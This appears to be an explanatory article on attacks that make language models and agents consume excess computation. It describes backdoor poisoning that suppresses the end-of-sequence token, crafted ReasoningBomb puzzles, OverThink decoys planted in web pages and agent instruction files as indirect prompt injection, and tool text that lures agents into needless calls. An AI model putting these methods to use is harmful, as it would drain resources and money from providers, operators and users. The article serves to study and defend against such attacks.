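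An attacker who can tamper with the model itself doesn't need to craft each input. In one poisoning experiment that the survey describes, fewer than 1 percent of the training examples were malicious. The trained model behaved normally unless a prompt contained the attacker's trigger, in which case it never produced the end-of-sequence token. The attack succeeded every time, and further safety training did not remove the behavior. Another attack, BitHydra, changes between one and four bits in the model's stored parameters and makes replies to all prompts run until something outside the model stops them. Both attacks require far more access than sending a prompt does, but inspecting incoming prompts may not reveal them.

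### Classifiers that write before they answer

Many operators use language models as classifiers, for example to sort customer messages or flag dangerous requests. If the model outputs only a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", the operator can limit the output to one token or compare the probabilities of the two labels directly. Suppressing the end-of-sequence token then has no effect, because the software doesn't need that token to stop. The amount of computation depends almost entirely on the message's length in tokens, so an attacker can still increase it by sending text that breaks into more tokens, as in the sponge-example experiments on text classifiers.

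A classifier that writes an analysis before its verdict is a text generator, so the longer it writes, the more computation it uses. If the analysis normally takes 300 tokens and the cap is 4,096, a crafted message could make the output up to 13.7 times as long. Gu and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that attackers can make safety classifiers of this kind use 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual.

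If the analysis reaches the cap, the classifier may stop before producing a label. The operator's software then needs a fallback, such as blocking the message, allowing it or sending it to a person. Asking for the label first would avoid this, since the software could read the label and discard the rest. But the label would then not benefit from the analysis, which is often the reason for using such a classifier.

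## Do ambiguous and unanswerable questions make reasoning models think without end?

Unanswerable questions make many reasoning models write more before they answer, but the replies usually end. Paradoxes such as "this sentence is false" don't make them reason endlessly either. In a 2025 study, most reasoning models wrote roughly two to four times as much when a simple question lacked a necessary fact. In 2026, tests of open models found smaller increases. A more persistent problem is that models often answer anyway, even after writing that information is missing.

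### How a reasoning model stops

A reasoning model ends its reasoning with a special token and then writes its answer. Like the end-of-sequence token, this token takes effect when the software picks it, and no separate program checks whether the reasoning is complete.

Training determines how likely the marker is at each point. In one common method, group relative policy optimization, the model makes several attempts at the same question. A program typically gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. Each attempt then gets a score:

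score = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes the tokens in positively scored attempts more likely and those in negatively scored ones less likely. If three of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so correct attempts score +1.29 and wrong ones −0.77. Training also adjusts the probability of the end-of-reasoning marker, so the model learns to stop where stopping led to correct answers.

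An unanswerable question has no correct answer for the model to match, so every attempt gets a reward of 0. Because that equals the average, the model learns nothing about when to stop. The reward also ignores length, so a correct answer after 5,000 tokens gets the same reward as one after 500. On hard problems, where another check sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, training can teach the model to keep going.

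Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the side effect in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*. They trained the model Qwen3-8B only on answerable problems and rewarded only correct final answers. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 37.1 to 64.6 percent, but its score on 274 problems with a missing premise fell from 22.8 to 8.7. When they removed premises from about 30 percent of the training problems and rewarded suitable responses to those problems, the missing-premise score reached 51.7 and competition accuracy was still 64.2 percent. The test problems were new to the model, but training and test used the same categories of good and bad response, which probably raised the score.

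### Five kinds of ill-posed question

An ill-posed question has no determinate answer, either because nothing fits or because more than one answer does.

| Kind | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Ana buys pens at 2 euros each. How much does she pay? | The number of pens is missing. |
| Contradiction | A rectangle measures 3 by 4 metres and has an area of 15 square metres. What is its perimeter? | The area would have to be 12. |
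| Ambiguous reference | Maria told Julia that she had won. Who won? | "She" could be either woman. |
| False presupposition | Who was king of France in 1950? | France had no king. |
| Self-reference | "This sentence is false." Is it true? | Each answer implies the opposite. |

A model can reply well to an unanswerable question without refusing. For the first example, it could ask how many pens Ana bought, or answer that n pens cost 2n euros. Tong and colleagues gave asking the highest reward, 1.0. A conditional answer got 0.6 and simply declining got 0.3. Stating an assumption and then answering got −0.3, and silently inventing the missing number got −1.0.

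### The missing-premise study

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) made unanswerable questions in three ways. They generated 50 formulas with undefined variables, attached the wrong questions to 300 elementary word problems, and removed one necessary fact from each of 582 grade-school problems and 58 competition problems. They checked the altered word problems by hand to exclude any that still had an answer.

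Removing a fact allows the fairest comparison, because the rest of the question stays the same. The table gives average reply lengths, in tokens, for some of the models on the grade-school problems. The last column shows how often a model pointed out the missing fact and either declined to answer or asked for more information.

| Model | Original question | Fact removed | Ratio | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
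| *Without reasoning training* | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 0.95 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 0.66 | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 0.89 | 44.0% |
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 2.4 | 55.7% |
| o1-mini | 449 | 762 | 1.7 | 40.0% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 3.9 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill (Qwen 32B) | 519 | 2,302 | 4.4 | 24.6% |

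Fan and colleagues describe the increase as two- to fourfold, but it was smaller for the models in the table on the competition problems, where o1-mini wrote only 15 percent more when a fact was missing. Not every reasoning model abstained less, since o1 abstained slightly more often than any of the models without reasoning training.

The distilled DeepSeek model had the longest average in the study, 12,911 tokens, on the formulas with undefined variables. GPT-4o's replies to the same formulas averaged 338 tokens.

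DeepSeek-R1 wrote about as many tokens for a grade-school question with a missing fact (3,246) as for an answerable competition problem (3,200). The extra text is wasteful, but a service with enough capacity for hard questions could handle it.

Doubts about whether the question had an answer usually appeared early in the models' reasoning. Fan and colleagues split the reasoning of four models into short steps and used GPT-4o to check each step for such doubts. On the grade-school problems, between 83 and 100 percent of replies contained one, and it first appeared, on average, between the second and fourth steps. DeepSeek-R1's replies contained a doubt 95.5 percent of the time, but it abstained in only 16.5 percent of them.

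DeepSeek-R1's replies averaged 54 steps, so most of their text came after the first doubt. Words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" appeared about 45 times per reply in its reasoning, compared with about 4 for the original questions. In an example from another model, s1.1, the reasoning returns to the wording of the question, tries assumptions, and casts doubt on them again.

Fan and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning without adequate length limits, and that the behavior spreads when developers train other models on the resulting text. To test the second idea, they took a small model that had not been trained to reason and trained it on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to the formulas. The model then wrote longer replies to grade-school problems, especially when a fact was missing, and declined to answer less often. This shows that the behavior can spread through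 training text, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning caused it in the first place.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of questions, but focused on whether models abstained rather than how much they wrote. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and cover six situations: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. For example, one question with missing context asks how much medicine to give a dog, and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

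To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24 percent less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. The automated judge used to identify abstentions agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time, so small differences between models may not mean much.

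Raising the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention rate stayed level or fell, depending on the dataset. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

As in the missing-premise study, the reasoning often expressed uncertainty that the final answer left out. But when Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the reasoning too, the judge wrongly counted more replies to answerable questions as abstentions, especially replies from s1.1. That model's training encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise itself. All of its replies in the missing-premise study contained doubts, and some of those doubts may have come from this habit rather than from noticing the missing premise.

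### Has the effect shrunk?

Developers have since replaced most of these models, and newer measurements show a smaller increase in length. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Renjie Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model averaged 2,839 tokens on questions with too little information, 7 percent more than the 2,658 it averaged on answerable ones. A 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model averaged 2,606 tokens on questions with too little information, 54 percent more than its 1,687 on answerable ones.

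That DeepSeek model is a smaller one from the same family as the model whose replies became 4.4 times as long in the 2025 study, and both date from early 2025. Some of the apparent improvement therefore probably comes from the choice of questions rather than from better models.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) report that four small models used 20 percent more tokens on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, an average of 1,261 compared with 1,055. The instructions warned the models that information might be missing and told them to stop as soon as possible if it was, which may have kept the difference small. The models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information. In a separate experiment, 83 people took about as long on unanswerable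 questions as on answerable ones.

Models still often detect a problem without acting on it. The Qwen3 model identified missing information in 52.9 percent of the relevant replies but abstained in only 21.1 percent. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't.

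Simple instructions can narrow this gap. When Renjie Gu and colleagues told the Qwen3 model to check first whether it had enough information, it abstained on 65.8 percent of the questions that didn't provide enough, and its replies to those questions fell to 960 tokens. Training it to judge every question before trying to solve it raised abstention to 72.4 percent and cut the length to 343 tokens, about an eighth of the original. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 97.5 percent to 94.0 percent with the instruction and 93.4 percent with the training.

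Tsvilodub and colleagues instead trained models with a reward that fell as more of the reasoning came after the model first mentioned that information was missing. Average length on unanswerable questions dropped from 1,261 tokens to 591, less than the 689 for answerable ones. A plain length penalty cut the average for unanswerable questions further, to 243, but reduced accuracy on answerable questions by about 9 percentage points, compared with 3 for the targeted reward.

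Larger commercial models differ widely in how often they challenge a bad question. The model-ranking site Arena describes BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91 percent of them, Qwen 3.5 78 percent, GPT-5.4 48 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37 percent. Newer versions of these models have since appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three judges, which may have favoured it. More reasoning didn't reliably improve the results, and in several model families it made them worse. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor had accepted at least half of such questions before the third quarter of 2025.

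Ambiguity is harder for models to catch than missing information. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of instructions for robots, reports that six models abstained in 41.3 percent of cases when the object in the instruction was absent, but in only 2.6 percent when the instruction could refer to more than one object. A model told to pick up "the cup" when two are in view will therefore usually choose one. GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings.

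When a model does abstain, its run may be short. In *DISCERN* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific work, the median definite answer at one stage used 4.9 to 7.4 times as many tokens as the median abstention. The abstentions and definite answers involved different tasks, so abstaining may not have caused the difference.

### Can a paradox freeze a machine?

A language model can continue without settling whether "this sentence is false" is true. Each forward pass does the same operations on that sentence as on any other with the same number of tokens.

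A program that tried to carry out the paradox could run forever. It might store "true" as the sentence's value, work out that the value should then be "false", change it, and repeat until the value stopped changing, which would never happen. A language model can instead write that each value implies the other, conclude that neither works, and stop.

Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, gives a similar example from algebra. If someone keeps replacing x with 2x − 3 on the right-hand side of the equation x = 2x − 3, that side becomes 4x − 9, then 8x − 21, and so on without end. Solving the equation directly gives x = 3.

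Bae tested four open models on 144 groups of statements that referred to one another in circles, along with non-circular versions for comparison. Some groups were true paradoxes, some had several solutions and some had exactly one. The models almost always finished their replies. Only 4.0 percent of replies reached the cap of 4,096 tokens, and most of those came from one model that reasons at length. But all four were general chat models, so dedicated reasoning models might write more.

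The models' main weakness was mistaking solvable puzzles for paradoxes. In one of Bae's examples, A says that B's statement is true, B says that C's is false, and C says that A's is false and B's is true. This looks paradoxical but has one solution, in which A and B are true and C is false. The models correctly answered 32 percent of circular puzzles with a single solution, compared with 72 percent of matched puzzles without the circle. They wrongly called the circular versions contradictory 31 percentage points more often than the matched ones.

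Some tests use the word "paradox" for puzzles that don't depend on a contradiction. For example, the "logical paradox" task in *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a study of loops in reasoning models, is a long deduction puzzle about what someone learns in each round. A model that loops on it may have lost track of the steps.

### Long reasoning and true loops

In a true loop, a model repeats the same passage until a cap stops it, whereas long deliberation keeps changing at least a little and ends on its own. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, says that ill-posed questions lead to "unproductive self-doubt loops", but the measurements behind this phrase don't show text that repeats exactly. On a scale where identical passages score 1, Fan and colleagues found that the average similarity between s1.1's reasoning steps was only slightly higher for questions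 with a missing fact (0.50) than for complete ones (0.45).

Average reply length doesn't show whether a model is thinking longer or failing to stop. An average of 3,000 tokens could mean that every reply ended at about 3,000, or that 90 percent ended at 1,000 and the other 10 percent ran to a cap of 21,000. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to report how many replies reached the cap, check those replies for repeated passages, and see whether they end when the cap is higher.

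Models can also reach a token cap on well-posed questions. On the medical questions in *Medmarks* (2026), one model reached a cap of about 32,000 tokens in 13 percent of cases and another in 8 percent, while the other models listed did so in 1 to 3 percent. Incorrect replies also tended to be longer than correct ones.

Models also do a lot of unnecessary reasoning on ordinary questions. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) sampled answers at regular points in the reasoning of six open models on standard tests. It classed 41 to 74 percent of the reasoning as redundant, depending on the model. A comparison between ill-posed and ordinary questions therefore leaves out the redundant reasoning common to both.

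The missing-premise study also doesn't show the largest increases an attacker could achieve. Fan and colleagues removed facts from the grade-school problems at random and didn't search for the questions that produced the longest replies. Their averages are closer to what an honest user might cause by forgetting a detail. An attacker could try many such questions and keep only those with the longest replies, or search for wording that makes the replies longer.

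## How much extra reasoning can an attacker force?

Crafted puzzles can make language models write about 16 times as much as for short factual questions, but only about 1.6 times as much as for competition mathematics. An attacker can also plant a puzzle in a web page or file that someone else's model reads. In one test, this made the model produce 46 times as much reasoning, and its answers were still correct. A planted puzzle adds roughly the same amount of reasoning to any question, so the multiple is largest for questions that normally need very little.

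### What a request costs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate what a provider spends on one request as

cost = κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

where κ is the cost of processing one token. Suppose a 60-token question normally leads to 900 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer, or 1,160 tokens in all. If a crafted question of the same length leads to 18,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is 18,260 and the request costs about 16 times as much.

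Of the input, the reasoning and the answer, the reasoning is the easiest to lengthen unnoticed. Services limit the length of the input, and users would notice an unusually long answer. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) points out that providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not show users the reasoning tokens.

The formula treats all tokens alike, but input tokens are cheaper because the model processes them all in one forward pass. Kumar and colleagues list GPT-5.5 Pro at $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens, 4.5 times as much. Providers generally charge for reasoning tokens as output.

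### Puzzles that take a long time to solve

Liu and colleagues trained a small language model to write short puzzles that make other models reason at length. To reward the puzzles likely to draw the longest replies, they trained a predictor that estimates reply length from a model's internal state just after it has read the puzzle. This takes about 0.2 milliseconds, whereas getting a full reply from a target model took 23 seconds for a weak puzzle and 191 seconds for a strong one. The estimates are rough, and on a model the predictor had not seen in training, it correctly picked the longer of two replies about 71 percent of the time.

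They tested the attack on ten models, two of them without reasoning training. Open models had a cap of 32,768 output tokens and commercial ones a cap of 64,000. The table gives average output, including reasoning, for some of the models. The last column is for puzzles of up to 256 tokens, the most effective of the three lengths they tried.

| Model | Short factual questions | Everyday reasoning questions | Competition mathematics | Attack puzzles |
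|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 6,407 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,394 | 3,739 | 12,662 | 24,024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 4,253 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 1,505 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 781 | 2,411 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| Kimi-K2 (no reasoning training) | 48 | 653 | 3,325 | 2,688 |
| Average of all ten | 1,158 | 4,267 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

The attack's average of 18,759 tokens is 16.2 times the average for factual questions, 4.4 times that for everyday reasoning questions and 1.6 times that for competition mathematics. The paper reports that the attack produces 6 to 7 times as many tokens as ordinary questions, which matches a comparison with the midpoint between the factual and everyday reasoning averages, about 2,713 tokens.

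The rows for commercial models are less reliable than the others because Liu and colleagues used only a tenth of each question set, to avoid burdening those services. By their rule, this leaves 15 attack puzzles, 10 factual questions, 3 competition problems and one everyday reasoning question.

Much of the effect comes from hard puzzles in general. Before its special training, the same small model wrote puzzles that led to an average of 13,904 tokens, so the training added about 35 percent. On Kimi-K2, the attack puzzles produced shorter replies than competition problems.

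The abstract describes the reasoning as "often effectively non-terminating". That may fit Nvidia's Nemotron-3, whose replies to the shortest puzzles averaged 32,530 tokens, within 1 percent of the 32,768-token cap. It fits DeepSeek-R1 less well. Its replies averaged 21,538 tokens under the same cap, so at most 66 percent of them can have reached it, and at least a third ended on their own.

### The ratio of 286.7

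*ReasoningBomb* also reports an "amplification ratio" of 286.7 for its shortest puzzles, which is the output length divided by the prompt length (about 17,096 tokens divided by about 60). Unlike the amplification factors discussed so far, this ratio doesn't compare the attack with an ordinary request. Ordinary factual questions have a ratio of 36.1, since a 32-token question leads to 1,158 tokens of output.

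The ratio can also fall while the provider's work increases. With puzzles of up to 512 tokens, the ratio was 46.8, a sixth as high, but the average output was slightly longer, at 17,570 tokens.

Liu and colleagues borrowed this ratio from network security, where an attacker sends small messages to a server that sends large replies to the victim. In those attacks, the ratio shows how much traffic an attacker with limited bandwidth can direct at the victim. Chatbot subscriptions usually limit messages rather than tokens, so a shorter prompt saves the attacker almost nothing. Liu and colleagues argue that the shortest prompt that still produces a near-maximal reply costs the provider most, but under their own cost formula, a longer prompt with the same reply would cost slightly more.

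### How 10 percent of requests took 64 percent of the time

To estimate the effect on other users, Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival. When attack puzzles made up 10 percent of the requests and the cap was 32,768 tokens, the puzzles took 64.3 percent of the computing time.

A short formula can check this result. If a fraction p of requests are attacks and each takes A times as much computing time as an ordinary request, then

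attackers' share = pA ÷ (pA + 1 − p)

If p is 0.1 and A is 6.5, the middle of the paper's reported range, the share is only 42 percent. A would have to be about 16.2 for the share to reach 64.3 percent.

The gap comes from the choice of ordinary traffic. Every ordinary request in the simulation was a short factual question, and the attack puzzles produced 16.2 times as many tokens as these questions. The table shows the formula's results for other kinds of traffic.

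| Ordinary traffic | Average tokens | A | Attackers' share at 10 percent of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 1,158 | 16.2 | 64% |
| Half factual, half everyday reasoning | 2,713 | 6.9 | 43% |
| Everyday reasoning questions | 4,267 | 4.4 | 33% |
| Competition mathematics | 11,926 | 1.6 | 15% |

A service that mostly answers quick questions would therefore lose far more of its capacity than one whose users already ask for long reasoning.

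The close match at 10 percent is partly luck, because the simulation measured time on one server while the token counts are averages over ten models. When attacks made up 1 percent of requests, the simulation gave a share of 20.7 percent, while the formula gives 14.1 percent. The simulation used only 100 ordinary requests, so the 1 percent result probably depended on a single attack puzzle.

Lower caps reduced the attackers' share to 57.2 percent at 16,384 tokens (A ≈ 12), 43.0 percent at 8,192 (A ≈ 6.8) and 27.4 percent at 4,096 (A ≈ 3.4).

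With the highest cap, the server completed 4.28 ordinary requests a minute under attack, about half the 8.52 it completed without an attack. If the server was always busy, losing 64 percent of its time should have cut this rate by 64 percent. Both results can be correct only if the attacks replaced unusually long ordinary requests or the server was sometimes idle.

### A search that uses only reply lengths

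Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, searched for prompts that produce long replies on services whose internals they could not see. Their method repeatedly changes a prompt, using the length of each reply to guide the next change. The attacker must pay for the tokens in every trial. Liu and colleagues object that the search also slows down as it succeeds, because better prompts produce longer replies.

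*ThinkTrap* reports that its attack can cut throughput to 1 percent of normal, a figure measured on the researchers' own server, which had 16 processors. The introduction explains this, but the abstract gives the figure directly after a sentence about tests on commercial services. Five attack requests a minute were enough to seriously degrade service on the researchers' server. Response times rose up to 100-fold, and in extreme cases the service failed completely. For the commercial services, which used models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini families, the paper reports excessively long replies, not outages.

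The hundredfold delay depends on the server's capacity as well as on the prompts, so it isn't an amplification factor either. If five attack requests arrived each minute and each ran for ten minutes, 50 would be running at once, all occupying memory. Slowing down a service with a hundred times as many processors by the same amount would take far more attack traffic.

### Decoys planted in documents

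Kumar and colleagues studied a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the victim's model reads, without needing to message the model. Chatbots and coding assistants read web pages, documents and code written by strangers. Anyone who can edit one of these sources can add a decoy, a puzzle unrelated to the user's question but presented so that the model has a reason to solve it. The model solves the decoy in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user as usual.

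The most effective decoys are long tasks with many small steps that the model can check. Problems that are hard for people don't necessarily take models the longest. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a simple Sudoku puzzle, but 8,923 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that when a model can't check its steps, it has little basis for going back and trying again.

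The table shows how a decoy affected OpenAI's model o1 on five tasks. The first two are factual questions about supplied text, and the others require the model to draw conclusions from a story.

| Task | Ordinary reasoning tokens | With decoy | Added | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on short passages (SQuAD) | 160 | 7,440 | 7,280 | 46 |
| Questions on web articles (FreshQA) | 570 | 7,150 | 6,580 | 13 |
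| Locating objects | 720 | 7,320 | 6,600 | 10 |
| Assigning people to jobs | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6,360 | 6 |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6,410 | 6 |

The decoy added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens on every task, so the factor of 46 mainly reflects how little reasoning o1 needed for short passages.

The total cost also rises less than the reasoning does, because the model has to read the document with or without the decoy. A FreshQA question comes with more than 7,000 tokens of input. If output tokens cost 4.5 times as much as input tokens, as with GPT-5.5 Pro, the decoy would multiply the total cost of a FreshQA question by about 4 instead of 13. For SQuAD, which has short passages, the factor would be about 34.

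Answers mostly stayed correct. o1 answered every SQuAD question correctly with and without the decoy, and its accuracy on FreshQA rose from 91 to 95 percent with the decoy. Some results were worse. For example, Claude 3.7's accuracy on the murder mysteries fell from 80 to 66 percent. That test had about 50 questions, so the drop is seven answers, and some of it may be chance.

An attacker who puts in more effort can force much more reasoning. On GPT-5, a general-purpose decoy multiplied reasoning on FreshQA by 6.4, while one optimised and fitted to the article multiplied it by 27.7. Accuracy with the optimised decoy was 86 percent, the same as without an attack. The attacker doesn't always need access to the target model. Decoys developed on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than decoys developed on DeepSeek-R1 itself. But decoys developed on o1-mini increased o1's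 reasoning only 2.9-fold.

Operators can give o1 a lower effort setting, which reduced the number of reasoning tokens it used under attack but not the factor by which the attack increased them. At low effort, the decoy raised reasoning from 350 to 4,940 tokens, a factor of 14. At high effort, the decoy raised it from 810 to 10,180 tokens, a factor of about 13.

Decoys also worked on coding agents, which can use even more computation through long chains of tool calls. In their most effective attacks, Kumar and colleagues put decoys in files that tell an agent how to do a task. Reasoning rose 4.3-fold in Codex with GPT-5.4, 2.8-fold in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and 12.7-fold in OpenCode with Kimi K2.6. The abstract reports a maximum of 17-fold for coding agents, but the highest figure in the paper's main results is 12.7-fold. The finished programs passed all their tests. Reasoning tokens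 don't capture all the extra computation, because some agents also wrote extra programs to solve the decoy. Claude Code's total output, including reasoning, rose about fourfold.

### Do models ignore decoys?

*ExtendAttack* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 appears to recognise OverThink's fixed decoy and disregard it, while less capable models often get distracted and answer the real question wrongly. The paper's own attack makes the question itself take more reasoning instead of attaching a separate puzzle. On o3 and o3-mini, it lengthened replies more than OverThink did in mathematics and coding, with little loss of accuracy. On other models, it lengthened replies less than OverThink did but preserved accuracy better.

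Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, found that a decoy increased o3-mini's reasoning 35-fold on SQuAD and fourfold on FreshQA. The two findings may be compatible. Mathematics and coding problems already take a lot of reasoning, so a decoy that adds a fixed amount would increase it by a smaller factor. The two teams may also have worded or placed their decoys differently.

In comparisons between these attacks, each team's own attack generally does better. When Kumar and colleagues planted ReasoningBomb puzzles in documents, they measured only a 12 percent increase in o1's reasoning, compared with a 14.6-fold increase from their own OverThink decoys. The puzzles were designed as direct questions, and a model seldom needs to solve one that merely appears in an article. When Liu and colleagues sent OverThink's decoys as direct prompts, the replies averaged 7,928 tokens, less than half as many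 as their own ReasoningBomb puzzles produced. But on GPT-5, the decoys produced 11,301 tokens, more than any version of ReasoningBomb.

### Who pays for the extra tokens

The cost falls on different people depending on how the attack reaches the model and how the service charges.

| Source of the attack | Pricing | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own prompt | Free or flat fee | The model's provider |
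| The attacker's own prompt | Per token | The attacker |
| Planted content | Free or flat fee for the user | The operator of the application |
| Planted content | Per token for the user | The user |

Liu and colleagues assume the attacker has a flat-fee subscription with a message limit, and perhaps several accounts to get around it. Kumar and colleagues give GPT-5's price as $10 per million output tokens. At that price, the replies to 1,000 *ReasoningBomb* puzzles would be worth about $68, compared with about $12 for 1,000 factual questions. The provider's actual costs may be lower.

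If the attacker pays per token, as *ThinkTrap* assumes, the attack becomes expensive for them, although other users may still have to wait. An attacker who plants content instead prepares it once, and someone else pays for the extra work that every later reader's request triggers. If the reasoning uses up the output limit, the victim may pay for an incomplete or empty answer.

### Tests on later models

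The models in these main tests now have successors. *ReasoningBomb*'s commercial targets, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, date from 2025, and several of OverThink's targets, including o1 and Claude 3.7, are older. Kumar and colleagues have extended their tests to newer models, up to Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026.

The paper found no sign that newer models resist decoys better. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens, 2.3 times Claude 3.7's 1,710. GPT-5 used about 3,600, roughly 1.7 times o3-mini's 2,180, though the paper's text gives the ratio as 1.3.

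Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. The OpenAI results support this. o3-mini and GPT-5 both used about 560 reasoning tokens on the unaltered questions, but the attack multiplied that by about 4 for o3-mini and about 6 for GPT-5. The evidence for Claude is weaker, because a model that reasons longer about everything would also use more tokens under attack, even if the decoy multiplied its reasoning by the same factor.

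Models of similar age can also differ more in output length than successive generations do. On the *ReasoningBomb* puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 3.6 times as many tokens as GPT-5, though they came out within months of each other.

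## Can an agent be led into an endless series of steps?

An attacker can lead an agent into a series of steps with no natural end. Whether the agent then stops depends on the software that runs it, because a cap on the length of each reply doesn't limit the number of replies. In one test, attacker-controlled tools made agents write up to 658 times as much as normal, but the attack ended after six tool calls. The agents usually still completed the task. A similar attack on a complete agent system, where the agent could run its own scripts, multiplied token use by about 2 to 16.

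### Why a cap on each reply doesn't cap the task

To run an agent, software sends a language model the user's request and a list of tools, such as a web search. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call. If the output is a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop normally ends when the model outputs a final answer. Whether it does so depends on the whole conversation so far, including tool results that strangers may have written.

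An agent that writes n replies of at most M tokens each can produce up to n × M tokens in total. With a cap of 4,000 tokens per reply, a task with five replies can produce up to 20,000 tokens and one with 500 replies up to 2 million, without any reply exceeding the cap.

Some agent software also limits the number of steps an agent can take. *Breaking Agents* (2024) describes attacks that make an agent repeat commands until it reaches such a limit, and notes that these loops are among the most common failures even without an attacker. But *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, argues that agents lack comprehensive controls on the resources they use. *Persistent Billable State*, by Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), reports that Luo and Dai's team used a testing tool to find 36 vulnerabilities that could exhaust resources in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

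### The cost of rereading the history

Each time the software calls the model, the model processes the conversation again, including earlier tool results. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the total input when every step adds the same amount of text:

total input = N × P + (N(N − 1) ÷ 2) × T

N is the number of calls, P is the length of the first prompt in tokens, and T is the number of tokens each step adds. Suppose the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. By the hundredth call, the conversation is 101,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 5.15 million tokens of input across all calls. After 200 calls, the total is 20.3 million, almost four times as much.

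SC Media quotes an example from OWASP's 2026 list in which the first turn of a session costs about $0.001 and the hundredth about $0.50. If the cost per turn rises linearly, the 100 turns cost about $25 in total, and 200 turns would cost about $100. Every request stays within its own budget, so a limit on individual requests wouldn't stop the session.

This growth slows once the conversation fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. The software then has to delete or summarise older material, so each further call costs roughly the same and the total rises at a steady rate. Many providers also store recently processed input, a practice called caching, and charge less when it is reused.

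Zhang and colleagues reran attacks with two providers to measure how much the history added to the cost, taking cached prices into account. Keeping the full tool results raised the average session cost by 21 to 36 percent. When the old results were deleted, the agents completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on them. When the results were compressed instead, they completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other.

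The largest figure in *Persistent Billable State* is 14,293, the ratio of a session's total input to the input of its first call. This isn't an amplification factor in the usual sense, because each call in an ordinary session also includes the earlier history. Without an attack, a session of ten calls has a ratio of 55 if each call adds as much text as the first prompt contained. At list prices, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, 136 times as much as the most expensive ordinary session, which cost $0.025.

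### A tool that keeps asking for another call

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, studied an attacker who controls a tool that an agent already uses. They left the tool's functions unchanged and altered only text that the model reads, such as descriptions and status messages. The altered text misleads the agent into making several unnecessary calls, each with a long stretch of filler. The tool still returns the correct result after the last call.

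They tested six models with a cap of 16,384 tokens per reply and a budget of six tool calls. The questions came from two standard collections, ToolBench and BFCL, and each needed only one tool. The table gives the average output per question for BFCL. An attack counted as successful only if the agent made the long series of calls and still completed the task.

| Model | Ordinary tokens | Tokens under attack | Factor | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
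|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436 | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395 | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174 | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95 | 98.0% | 92.4% |
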